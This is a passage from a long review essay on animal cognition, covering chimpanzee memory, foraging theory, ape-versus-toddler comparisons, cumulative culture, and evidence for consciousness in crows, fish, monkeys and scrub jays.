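Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, became famous for apparently having a better memory than people. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa showed Ayumu and a group of university students five numerals scattered across a touchscreen, then covered the numerals with white squares. Ayumu and the students had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for about two-thirds of a second, both got about 80 per cent of trials right. When the numerals appeared for only a fifth of a second, which leaves little time to move the eyes around the screen, the students fell to about 40 per cent while Ayumu stayed at about 80.

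Ayumu, a chimpanzee, had practised much more than the students. Silberberg and Kearns found that people matched his accuracy after practice (*Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans as a function of practice*, 2009). Cook and Wilson also found that trained people could do as well (*Do chimpanzees have better spatial working memory than humans?*, 2010). These results remove the evidence that chimpanzees have better memories for such displays, but they show no human advantage either, since a chimpanzee and a student do about equally well with practice.

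Mistakes on this kind of task can have causes besides forgetting. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, chimpanzees became less accurate with more numerals, both when they had to remember them and when the numerals stayed on the screen. Part of the difficulty was putting two-digit numbers in order.

Ayumu saw all the numerals at once, but animals seem to be much worse at remembering the order of things that appear one after another. Lind and Jon-And argue that an animal keeps only a fading trace of each recent event, strongest for the latest, and no exact record of their order. They cite an analysis of more than 100 experiments that fits this model.

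In one of these experiments, researchers trained zebra finches to respond to the sound patterns ABA and BAB, but not to patterns such as ABB or BAA. A bird that had learned the rule "the first and last sounds are the same" should also respond to ABBA. The finches mostly ignored ABBA and responded to ABAB, where the first and last sounds differ. Fading traces explain this. The last three sounds of ABBA are BBA, which the birds had learned to ignore, while the last three sounds of ABAB are BAB, which had brought rewards.

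Lind and Jon-And question another well-known result on similar grounds. Liao and colleagues trained two crows to peck four brackets in a nested order, such as { ( ) }, and concluded that the birds could embed one structure inside another, as people do in complex sentences. Rey and Fagot pointed out that the last two symbols always had a box around them. The crows could have produced nested sequences without understanding nesting, by learning to leave boxed symbols until last and to peck each closing bracket after its partner.

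The number of attempts needed to learn long sequences of actions may limit what animals can invent. If an animal has *m* possible actions and tries sequences of *l* actions at random, there are *m*<sup>*l*</sup> possible sequences. If *r* of these bring a reward, the animal needs about *m*<sup>*l*</sup>/*r* attempts on average to find one. With ten actions and one successful sequence, three steps take about 1,000 attempts and ten steps take about 10 billion. Chaining greatly reduces the number of attempts when the animal can build up the sequence gradually from the reward. Even so, young chimpanzees need nearly four years to put together the five basic actions for cracking a nut with stones. A Yanomamö hunter who smokes out an armadillo also carries out a long sequence, but he can use reasoning or what he has been taught to rule out most of the useless actions.

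### Memory for places, rivals and nest sites

Clark's nutcracker, a relative of crows from the mountains of western North America, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn in thousands of separate places and lives on them for months. Vander Wall's *An experimental analysis of cache recovery in Clark's nutcracker* (1982) suggests that the birds probably remember where the seeds are, rather than finding them by smell or by digging at random. Birds that had buried seeds in an aviary found them much more accurately than birds that hadn't. When Vander Wall moved the landmarks at one end of the aviary, the birds there missed the seeds by about the same distance. Balda and Kamil (1992) found in *Long-term spatial memory in Clark's nutcracker* that the birds still did better than chance after 285 days.

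Lions judge whether they can win a fight before they start it. In *Roaring and numerical assessment in contests between groups of female lions* (1994), McComb, Packer and Pusey played prides in Tanzania recordings of unfamiliar females roaring. Resident females were less likely to approach the loudspeaker, and approached more cautiously, when they heard three intruders rather than one. They also took their own numbers into account and sometimes roared to summon absent companions. The decision seems to involve comparing the two sides, since a lion that responded only to noise wouldn't consider how many companions she had. This doesn't require counting, because three lions make more noise than one and a rough impression of the amount of roaring might be enough.

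Honeybee swarms make a more complicated choice when they look for a new home. After a colony splits, thousands of bees hang in a cluster while a few hundred scouts search. A scout that finds a good cavity returns and dances to show its direction and distance, repeating the dance more times for a better site. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it themselves. Each scout dances less after each trip, so support for poor sites soon fades. Once enough scouts have gathered at one site, they signal the swarm to prepare for flight. Seeley and Buhrman tested how well swarms choose in *Nest-site selection in honey bees* (2001) by offering them one good nest box and four mediocre ones. Four of the five swarms chose the good box.

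The swarm usually finds the best of the five boxes, even though a scout may visit only one, because scouts from better sites recruit other bees faster. The intelligence belongs to the group more than to any member, much as it does in human communities of knowledge, although a swarm can't use the same method to design a better nest box.

### When to leave a patch of food

A bird picking berries from a bush finds them quickly at first and then more slowly as the bush empties, so it has to decide when to fly to the next one. It wastes time travelling if it leaves too soon, or searching an almost empty bush if it stays too long. The ecologist Eric Charnov worked out in *Optimal foraging, the marginal value theorem* (1976) that a forager should leave a patch of food when its current rate of gain there falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time.

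Suppose that a bird gains 10*t*/(*t* + 4) grams of food after *t* minutes in a patch, all patches are alike and the flight between them takes *T* minutes. Its average rate is the food from one patch divided by the time for one full cycle:

average rate = 10*t* / [(*t* + 4)(*t* + *T*)]

Its current rate of gain after *t* minutes is the slope of the gain curve, 40/(*t* + 4)². Setting the two rates equal and simplifying gives *t*² = 4*T*, so the best stay is 2√*T*. The bird should therefore stay for 6 minutes if travel takes 9 minutes, and for 10 minutes if travel takes 25. The table compares four lengths of stay.

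| Stay (minutes) | Food from the patch (grams) | Current rate on leaving | Average rate, 9-minute travel | Average rate, 25-minute travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.19 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.20 | 0.38 | **0.20** |
| 20 | 8.3 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The highest figure in each column is in bold, and in both cases the current rate has just fallen to the average. When patches are far apart, the habitat's average is lower, so a nearly empty patch is worth searching longer.

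Real foragers fit the marginal value theorem's general prediction better than its exact numbers. In *Optimal foraging in great tits* (1977), Cowie had captive great tits search artificial trees for mealworms hidden in pots of sawdust. He made some pots harder to open, which had the same effect as a longer journey. The birds stayed longer when moving on took more time, and the lengths of their stays were close to those predicted once he accounted for the energy they used. But in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (2001), Nonacs concludes that foragers usually stay longer than the theorem predicts. He argues that staying longer can be sensible if hunger and predators also matter, since the theorem accounts only for the rate of gain.

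Another possible reason is that, using the numbers above, a bird with a travel time of 9 minutes loses less food by staying 3 minutes too long than by leaving 3 minutes too early. A forager that can't judge its rate of gain precisely should therefore err on the side of staying. With the same travel time, staying for 10 minutes instead of 6 lowers the average rate of gain by only about 6 per cent.

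A bird could forage this way without doing the mathematics. It could leave a patch after a certain time without finding food, and shorten that time in rich habitats. Natural selection or ordinary learning could adjust this rule until it worked well. The theorem describes how a good forager behaves, and many different kinds of mind could produce that behaviour.

### Specialised and general ability

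A general ability helps an animal with many kinds of unfamiliar problem, while a specialised one helps with a narrow range. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, have a specialised memory. In *Performance of four seed-caching corvid species in operant tests of nonspatial and spatial memory* (1995), Olson and colleagues compared them with three kinds of jay that depend less on buried seeds. The nutcrackers were best at remembering locations on a screen but had no such advantage with colours. Their dependence on buried seeds seems to have favoured better memory for places, but not better memory overall.

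Evidence is mixed on whether animals that use tools understand physical problems better than their relatives that don't. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that woodpecker finches, which use tools, did no better on physical problems than small tree finches, which don't. New Caledonian crows did outperform related birds that don't use tools, but according to the review, it is uncertain whether their advantage extends beyond tools. The lack of transfer between water tasks is another reason for caution, though those tasks may be poor tests of understanding.

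Pothos and Widdows treat skills such as homing in pigeons as default competencies, which most members of a species have through evolution. On their view, we wouldn't call a pigeon intelligent for finding its way home, any more than we would a person for learning to walk. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't cover animals' ability to solve problems they didn't evolve to solve. Pigeons have learned to recognise malignant tissue, and captive crows have dropped stones into water, which wild crows aren't known to do. In the laboratory, though, a person has usually chosen the problem, broken it into steps and supplied the reward.

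High ability on particular tasks is therefore widespread, but it hasn't made any of these species dominant. A nutcracker can remember more hiding places than most people could, but it can't protect the pine forests it depends on. If "intelligence" means excelling at a demanding mental task, it is not enough for dominance. A critic could dismiss the earlier calculator example because a calculator has no goals, but crows and lions have goals and pursue them skilfully.

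The evidence is a weaker objection to explaining human dominance by intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, because a species can excel at one task and still score poorly across a wide range of environments. Humans may still do well in a far wider range of environments than other animals, but the evidence doesn't establish this, since most experiments test a few animals on a few tasks and seldom give the same individuals a broad set of unfamiliar problems.

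The claim about causal intelligence also holds up, but it depends more on which of the rival explanations is right. If learned associations account for nearly everything that crows do with stones, strings and tools, humans reason about causes far better than animals do, as Tooby and DeVore would expect. If Gruber's crows really plan several steps ahead, the gap is narrower, and human power must depend more on how far ahead people can plan, or on what they learn from one another. At present, the evidence that animals remember hidden objects is stronger than the evidence that they understand causes, so these experiments leave room for a large human advantage in working out why things happen.

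## Where apes and children differ

Comparing adult humans with apes can't show whether humans are better at reasoning or mainly at learning from others, because every adult has spent decades absorbing other people's knowledge. Young children have absorbed much less. If humans are simply more intelligent, children should do better than apes on every kind of mental task. If the human advantage lies mainly in learning from others, then at some age children should be no better than apes at tasks involving objects but already much better at tasks involving people.

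### The same tests for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo and were ten years old on average. The orangutans lived in a care centre in Indonesia and averaged six. The children had been talking for about a year but were several years from reading and school. Each participant worked with one human experimenter for a total of three to five hours over several days.

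Ten tasks were about the physical world. Participants had to track a hidden reward as containers moved, choose the larger of two amounts, use a noise to locate a reward, or use a stick to reach something. The other six tasks were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing gesture and working out what a person was trying and failing to do. In one social-learning task, the experimenter showed how to get food or a toy out of a tube. Children tended to copy her, while apes bit the tube and tried to break it, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007).

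| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Others' gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to acquire most of their other abilities. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Henrich likewise argues that individual humans owe much of their cleverness to their culture.

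The averages make the pattern look clearer than it is. Social learning makes up a third of the social score but was tested in only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to about 20. Participants could also succeed by chance in 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only 33 per cent of the social ones, so an ape that understood nothing would still get a fair physical score and a very low social one.

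The tie on causality is the most misleading figure for anyone interested in Tooby and DeVore's causal intelligence, because it depends on one of the four tasks. Children did better than chimpanzees on the other three. For example, when they had to infer from a noise where the reward was, children were right 85 per cent of the time and chimpanzees 61 per cent. The fourth task was a single trial with a stick, in which 74 per cent of chimpanzees and 23 per cent of children succeeded. Without that trial, children score about 80 per cent and chimpanzees 63.

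Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge another interpretation. Humans may be unusually good at understanding causes they can't see, of which other people's thoughts may be just one example. In that case the human advantage would be a kind of reasoning rather than a social skill, though the researchers suggest it could have evolved for understanding people and only later extended to objects.

### Objections to the comparison

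According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers picked an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The tie on physical tasks is therefore partly a result of the study's design, and ten-year-olds would easily win. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts only that there is an age at which children and chimpanzees tie on these tasks. Herrmann and colleagues argue that higher general intelligence should put children ahead by the same amount on both physical and social tasks. But this follows only if every part of general intelligence matures at the same speed. If reasoning about objects develops slowly and social skills develop early, a more intelligent species could produce the same scores.

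Tomasello and Moll (2010) add in *The Gap is Social* that further analysis of the scores found no general factor like *g*. But *g* only concerns differences within a group, so its absence doesn't show that two species have the same general ability.

The tests may also not be sensitive enough to detect differences in general ability. Researchers have since given the tests to many other species, and *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* both report scores close to those of apes. Either these animals are about as clever as chimpanzees, or the tests fail to measure some of what makes species differ, in which case a tie between children and chimpanzees is weaker evidence that their general ability is similar.

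Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the apes and children in studies like this one differ in more than species. Researchers test the apes, but not the children, in cages. The children come from families who answer advertisements, while the apes are whichever ones a sanctuary happens to have. Most importantly, the children have spent their lives among people who point at things, and most of the apes haven't. Leavens and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which children were better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. Two of those apes, the orangutan Chantek and the chimpanzee Erika, had grown up in human surroundings, and they did about as well as the children. Unequal practice also explained Ayumu's apparently superhuman memory.

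Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant effect of using a human rather than an ape partner. The children were also shyer than the apes with new people and objects, so discomfort is unlikely to explain the apes' low social scores. Later experiments answered some of the other objections. Kalan and Tennie (2026) report in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* that apes still didn't copy particular actions when trained apes demonstrated them, and that children still copied when they were behind bars. Barriers may matter for some species, though. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* reports that dogs did worse at following pointing from behind a barrier. Children in a similar test got almost everything right with or without one, but the task may have been too easy to show any effect.

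These replies deal with the cages and the human experimenters better than with the children's upbringing. Tomasello and Moll accept that upbringing is essential. They think a child raised alone on a desert island would think much like an ape, because there would be no culture to absorb. But they argue that apes lack the ability to absorb culture, and cite an experiment with three young chimpanzees raised by people. A human partner worked with each chimpanzee to get food out of a device, then suddenly stopped. None of the chimpanzees tried to get the partner to start again, whereas every child in a similar experiment tried at least once. However, three animals is a very small sample, and Leavens and colleagues cite later studies in which chimpanzees did try to get a partner to start again.

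The comparison is good evidence that toddlers learn from people much more readily than sanctuary apes do. It is much weaker evidence that the two species reason equally well about objects, or that children's social skills are inborn. Birch and Heyes suggest that children learn how to imitate from other people, and these results can't rule that out.

### The three-stage puzzle box

Copying a single action is much simpler than building up culture over time. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) therefore gave groups of animals and children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. Sliding a door gave a modest reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and gave a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still and gave the best one. The animals got food, and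 the children, who were three or four years old, got stickers.

| | Time with the box | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capuchin monkeys | 53 hours | None reached stage three; two reached stage two |
| Chimpanzees | 30 hours | One of 33 reached stage three; four more reached stage two |
| Children | 2.5 hours | At least two children reached stage three in five of eight groups |

The children told each other what to do, copied one another's actions and gave away some of their stickers. Those who received more of this help tended to get further. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, the researchers didn't observe this behaviour in the monkeys or chimpanzees. They proposed that cumulative culture depends on a package of abilities that includes teaching, imitation, language and a willingness to help.

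The experiment didn't initially include children working alone, as *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* points out, so it couldn't show that they needed one another. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, a follow-up co-written by Dean, added this comparison and found that some children could reach the last stage without help. This is awkward for the culture view, because if a child can solve the box alone and almost no chimpanzee can solve it even in a group, part of the difference must come from individual problem-solving, or from how persistently and playfully children explore.

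Teaching and imitation may not be essential either. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, asked people to build baskets for carrying rice, with each person learning from those who came before. Baskets improved just as much when people could only examine finished ones as when they could imitate or receive teaching, though teaching made the baskets more robust. The participants were adults who had been learning from their culture all their lives, so the result doesn't show how such learning began. But it suggests that a person who can work out how an object was made doesn't need to copy every action.

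The chimpanzees may also have been content with the rewards they already knew how to get. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers taught chimpanzees a laborious way to get a token out of a box, then let them watch another chimpanzee use a quicker method. Only a small minority switched. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of those that watched a skilled chimpanzee switched to a better method. Chimpanzees can evidently learn better methods but often don't adopt them while their old one still works.

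### Learning what no individual invented

Two studies from 2024 suggest that other animals can learn from one another things they fail to work out alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges and colleagues (2024) gave bumblebees a box that held sugar water. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab to reach the sugar. Colonies that had the box for up to 24 days never opened it. To train some bees to open it, the researchers had to add a temporary reward at the first step. Five of 15 untrained bees then learned to open the box by spending time at it with a trained bee, although they were never rewarded for the first step.

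van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, did something similar with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open and put the ball in. None of the chimpanzees managed this in three months, even though they had everything they needed. The researchers then taught one member of each group, and 14 others learned the skill over the following months.

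The claim that only humans can learn skills they could not invent themselves is therefore too simple. But in both studies, people devised the solution and trained the demonstrators to use it. The learners picked up a fixed solution, and nobody showed that they improved it. In Henrich's model, skills build up only when some learners surpass the person they copied.

Caldwell (2018), in *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture*, explains that one round of learning is not enough to show that culture is building up, because watching a skilled individual might simply save the learner time. Researchers need to find that later learners gain more from watching than earlier ones did. In one of Caldwell's experiments, people had five minutes to watch others make paper planes and five minutes to make their own. Participants later in the chain made planes that flew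 further, although they had no more time than the first participants. Neither the bees nor the chimpanzees have passed a test of this kind.

Some wild chimpanzees may have accumulated improvements without human help. Boesch argued that their techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey or termites look like additions to simpler techniques that chimpanzees share more widely. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that researchers have inferred this history but not documented it. Even if Boesch is right, the improvements seem to have been few and slow.

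If an insect can learn from another insect something it could not invent, as in the bee study, this sort of social learning doesn't require a large brain. The human advantage may come from more accurate copying, more teaching, or a greater ability to improve what is copied. That last ability would count at least partly as individual intelligence.

### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, attribute the human advantage to reasoning about relations between relations, which they argue only humans can do. They accept that many animals notice relations between things, such as one branch being longer than another or two objects looking the same.

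Suppose an animal sees a pair of identical shapes, such as two circles, and must match it with either a pair of squares or a triangle and a star. None of the new shapes match the circles, but the animal can still choose correctly by noticing that the two squares are related to each other in the same way as the two circles. Analogies have this structure too. A key is to a lock as a can opener is to a can, even though a lock looks nothing like a can.

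This ability could matter a great deal for power over other species. A hunter who has seen smoke drive bees from a nest might realise that smoke could also drive an animal from a burrow. Penn and colleagues think the same ability lets people reason about causes they can't observe, such as gravity or another person's beliefs. Their view would fit the finding that children did better than apes on most of the causal tasks in Herrmann's study, and it would mean that culture results from how individual humans think.

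Some animals have passed tests that seem to require relational reasoning. In the early 1980s Gillan, Premack and Woodruff reported that a chimpanzee called Sarah could complete analogies, including the one about the lock and the can. But she had spent years learning to use plastic symbols for words. Smirnova and colleagues (2015), in *Crows spontaneously exhibit analogical reasoning*, trained two hooded crows to match items that were identical or shared a feature. The birds then matched pairs by how the items in each pair were related, without training on that problem.

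Penn and colleagues have a possible reply to results like the crows', which is that an animal could choose the pair with the same amount of variety without comparing relations. Two circles and two squares are both uniform, while a triangle and a star are varied. This explanation is plausible for simple pairs but less so for Sarah's locks and cans, which have no obvious visual pattern to match.

Children's development is a more serious difficulty. Young children often fail the matching task, but Christie and Gentner found in *Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task* (2014) that learning a word for the relation can help them pass. Relational reasoning may therefore depend partly on language, which children learn from other people. Tomasello and Moll also doubt that skill with analogies could explain the results of Herrmann's tests, or the existence of languages and institutions.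 Their doubt about institutions seems fair, but analogy might still have helped people invent many of the things that culture then preserved.

### Weighing evidence and informing a partner

Recent experiments suggest that apes reason better than some of these accounts assume. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf et al., 2025) describes experiments in which researchers hid food in one of two boxes and gave chimpanzees a clue about where it was. Once a chimpanzee had chosen a box, the researchers gave it a clue favouring the other box and let it choose again. Some clues were strong, such as a glimpse of the food, and others were weak, such as a rattling sound. The chimpanzees tended to switch boxes when the new clue was stronger and keep their first choice when it was weaker.

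A chimpanzee could do this by following whichever clue it had learned to trust most. So the researchers also undermined some clues, for instance by revealing that a stone had made the rattling noise. The chimpanzees took this into account, which is harder to explain as a simple preference for seeing over hearing. They seem to keep track of why they chose a box, a form of metacognition. This narrows the gap in individual reasoning, though choosing between two boxes is still much easier than inferring the layout of an armadillo's burrow from smoke.

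Tomasello had argued that apes don't point to inform others of things they need to know. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) also tested whether apes notice what a partner doesn't know. A person looked for a treat under one of several cups while a bonobo watched. The person had seen where the treat was in only some of the trials. The three bonobos pointed sooner and more often when the person hadn't seen it.

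The person gave the bonobo the treat after finding it, so the bonobos had a selfish reason to point. They adjusted a request to what their partner knew, which is different from teaching for the learner's benefit and far from the instruction that the children gave one another at the puzzle box. The bonobos had lived closely with people, so their success supports Leavens and colleagues' argument that upbringing affects how apes do on social tests. It also makes it less likely that apes lack these skills completely.

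### What would separate the two views

The direct experiment would be to raise children with no culture and see how well they reasoned as adults. This would be unethical, and it might not settle much, since extreme isolation would harm the children in other ways. Researchers instead have to look for cases where the two views predict different results.

Researchers could follow children in societies with very different tools, number words and schooling, and give them unfamiliar physical problems as they grow up. If they all overtook apes at about the same age and by about the same amount, this would favour the view that human reasoning develops largely by itself. If their lead depended on what they had been taught, this would suggest a larger role for culture. There is already some evidence that culture affects reasoning about space. Boesch (2007), in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?*,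 reports that Inuit and Aboriginal Australian children learn early to think about space in terms of distances and coordinates, while Ebrié farming children in West Africa learn this much later or, in many cases, apparently not at all. But even a lead that appeared in every society would not rule out culture as the cause, because children in every society learn a language.

Experiments with apes could avoid this problem. Researchers could train one chimpanzee to use a simple tool in a task that leaves plenty of room for better techniques, then let a second learn from the first, a third from the second, and so on. They would have to ensure that the skill passed accurately from one animal to the next and that improvements brought large enough rewards to be worth adopting. If the technique then improved steadily along the chain, apes would already have enough individual ability and lack only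 reliable ways of learning from one another, as the culture view implies. If each chimpanzee copied the technique well but none improved it, apes would lack the ability to see how something could work better, which would favour the intelligence view. The 2024 chimpanzee study covers only the first step of such a chain.

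## Which animals are conscious, and what consciousness lets them do

The experiments with apes and children concern reasoning and learning. The consciousness explanation depends instead on whether humans have a kind of consciousness that other animals lack, and whether consciousness lets an animal do anything it couldn't do otherwise.

### The New York declaration

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers issued *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), which concerns phenomenal consciousness. The signatories find "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds. For all other vertebrates, and for many invertebrates such as insects, octopuses and crabs, they claim only "at least a realistic possibility". They add that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect the animal, which could be right even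 if most of these animals feel nothing. On their page, *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, the organisers explain that they chose a declaration over a review article because it could show broad agreement.

Some of the evidence that invertebrates are conscious comes from tests of pain. In 2021 Robyn Crook let octopuses choose between two chambers, then injected some of them with acid in the chamber they preferred. These octopuses later avoided that chamber. When Crook gave them a local anaesthetic in the other chamber, they came to prefer that one. Octopuses that had received only salt water did neither. If a rat behaved like this, most researchers would conclude that the acid hurt and the anaesthetic brought relief.

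LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are*, objects that reactions to injury or danger are poor evidence of feeling. A rat in danger freezes and its heart beats faster, but he argues that the brain circuits behind these reactions do not produce the feeling of fear. The octopuses' preference was learned, so the objection applies less directly to them. But LeDoux also points out that people learn many things unconsciously, including some responses to threats.

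In *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, published in The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau disputes both the declaration's evidence and its claim of wide agreement. Although 480 researchers had signed it, he notes that some well-known sceptics doubt that even rodents are conscious. Lau would like to believe that birds and other mammals have experiences, but he objects that nobody can yet measure phenomenal consciousness reliably, so the organisers rely on signs of learning, memory and problem-solving. Decapitated insects and even plants show some signs of learning. Jonathan Birch, one of the organisers, told Lau that experience and flexible behaviour are different concepts but may turn out to be the same thing in practice, or closely tied.

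Lau's criticism gives no reason to think that only humans are conscious. *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) reports that some authors do argue this, on the grounds that consciousness requires language. Their view has the awkward consequence that a baby who screams during an injection feels nothing.

### Crows that report what they saw

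The best-known evidence from birds comes from two carrion crows. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020), Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained them to report whether they had seen a grey square. The square appeared in half the trials, sometimes so faintly that the crows noticed it only about half the time. After a 2.5-second delay, a red or blue cue appeared. A crow that had seen the square had to respond to red and ignore blue, while a crow that hadn't seen it had to do the opposite. Until the cue appeared, the crow couldn't know whether it would have to move, so its brain activity during the delay couldn't be preparation for a particular movement.

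The researchers recorded 488 nerve cells in a part of the forebrain with a similar function to the prefrontal cortex in mammals. Güntürkün (2021) explains in *The conscious crow* that 262 of these cells responded to the task and fell into two groups. One group fired as soon as the square appeared, and more strongly when it was brighter. The other fired mainly during the delay and predicted what the crow would report. Its activity also matched the crow's reports of squares that hadn't appeared.

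This fits the global workspace theory of consciousness. In that theory, a specialised part of the brain first processes a sight or sound unconsciously, and the animal becomes conscious of it only if the activity spreads through a central network to many other areas. Güntürkün considers the results evidence of consciousness in birds. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, so if both are conscious, either that ancestor already had the basis for consciousness or consciousness evolved more than once.

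Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, accepts Nieder and colleagues' recordings from crows' brains but not the conclusion that they show consciousness. The crow had to decide whether a square was there, and any decision like that must leave some trace in the brain. If such a trace were enough to show consciousness, every animal that makes choices would be conscious. Nieder and colleagues themselves leave it unclear whether crows have phenomenal consciousness. The experiment does show that a crow can hold information about what it saw and use it under a rule it learns only later, which is good evidence of access consciousness.

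*Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) reviews the wider evidence from bird brains and behaviour and is more cautious than the declaration, finding that the evidence is growing but doesn't yet allow a strong conclusion. Still, hardly any of these authors believe that humans are the only conscious animals, which would mean that birds and all other mammals feel nothing. The consciousness explanation therefore has to rely on a special kind of consciousness, such as self-awareness, metacognition or autonoetic consciousness.

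### Fish in front of mirrors

Gordon Gallup introduced the mirror test in 1970. He gave chimpanzees several days with a mirror, then anaesthetised them and put dye on an eyebrow and an ear, where they could see it only in a reflection. After waking, the chimpanzees seldom touched the marks until he brought back the mirror. Gallup concluded that they recognised themselves.

For decades, few species besides the great apes seemed to pass the mirror test. Then Masanori Kohda and colleagues tested the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. A wrasse that meets a mirror first attacks its reflection, then later behaves oddly in front of the glass, such as by swimming upside down. The researchers injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat, and fish that saw it in the mirror scraped their throats on nearby surfaces.

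In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022), Kohda and colleagues found that all 14 new fish scraped their throats after receiving a brown mark, but only when they had a mirror, so itching alone doesn't explain the scraping. Seeing another fish with the same mark didn't make them scrape. A deeper injection made them scrape without a mirror, which suggests that irritation can also produce the behaviour. The fish ignored blue and green marks. A brown mark looks more like a parasite, so cleaner fish may pass the mirror test only when they have reason to care about the mark.

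In a 2023 follow-up, wrasse that had passed the mirror test attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. When the researchers combined one fish's face with another's body, the wrasse did not attack the picture if the face was their own. The fish had apparently learned what they looked like, not just that a reflection moves when they do.

Knowing one's own face is a modest kind of self-awareness. A fish could use it to find a parasite without thinking about its own character or future. Failing the mirror test is also weak evidence that an animal lacks self-awareness. Garter snakes, which rely mainly on smell, investigated their own scent longest when researchers had added another smell to it. Kohda and colleagues concluded in 2022 that scientists must revise either their view of which animals are self-aware or their view of what the mirror test shows. Either way, recognising oneself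 in a mirror can't explain human dominance.

### Monkeys that know when they remember

In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001), Robert Hampton tested whether two monkeys could tell that they had forgotten something. A monkey saw an image on a screen and, after a delay, could usually choose whether to take a test, which was to pick the same image out of several. A correct answer brought a peanut, a wrong answer nothing, and declining the test a less attractive pellet. In the remaining trials, the monkey had to take the test.

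Suppose a monkey remembers half of the images and guesses the rest from four options. On compulsory tests it would be right 62.5 per cent of the time, the half it remembers plus a quarter of the other half. If it could decline tests, it would do no better on the ones it took by declining at random, but it would get them all right by declining whenever it had forgotten. Hampton's monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on the compulsory ones. They also declined more often when he left out the first image, so that they had nothing to remember.

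The monkeys had to choose before they saw the options, so they couldn't judge how hard the test looked. Some other studies lack this control. *Subjective decision threshold for accurate visual detection performance in rats* describes an experiment by Foote and Crystal in which rats could decline to judge the length of a sound. A rat might decline simply because it has learned that sounds of intermediate length rarely lead to food.

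Hampton's monkeys seem to have acted on some internal sign of whether they remembered, which counts as metacognition. A weak memory trace might have triggered the decision to decline the test without any feeling of having forgotten. People can also say they are unsure, explain why and ask someone else, but the experiment provides no evidence that monkeys can do this.

### Jays and ravens that prepare for later

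Autonoetic consciousness is the most promising candidate for a uniquely human kind of consciousness, and Tulving based his claim about civilisation on it. Birds that store food are the strongest challenge to the idea that only humans have it.

In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays* (1998), Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide peanuts and wax worms in trays of sand. Jays prefer worms to peanuts, but some of the birds had learned that worms were still fresh after four hours and rotten after 124. These birds searched for worms after the shorter delay and peanuts after the longer one. The researchers had removed the food and replaced the sand, so smell couldn't guide the search. Other jays, which had always found fresh worms, still searched for worms after 124 hours. The first group must have remembered what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago.

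In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (2007), Caroline Raby and colleagues tested whether jays also prepare for the future. The birds spent some mornings in a compartment where they got breakfast and others in one where they didn't. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them pine nuts they could store, and the jays hid about three times as many in the compartment without breakfast. They may have hidden food there because they linked that compartment with hunger, so in a second experiment both compartments provided breakfast, but one always had peanuts and the other dog biscuits. The jays tended to hide each food in the compartment that didn't usually provide it.

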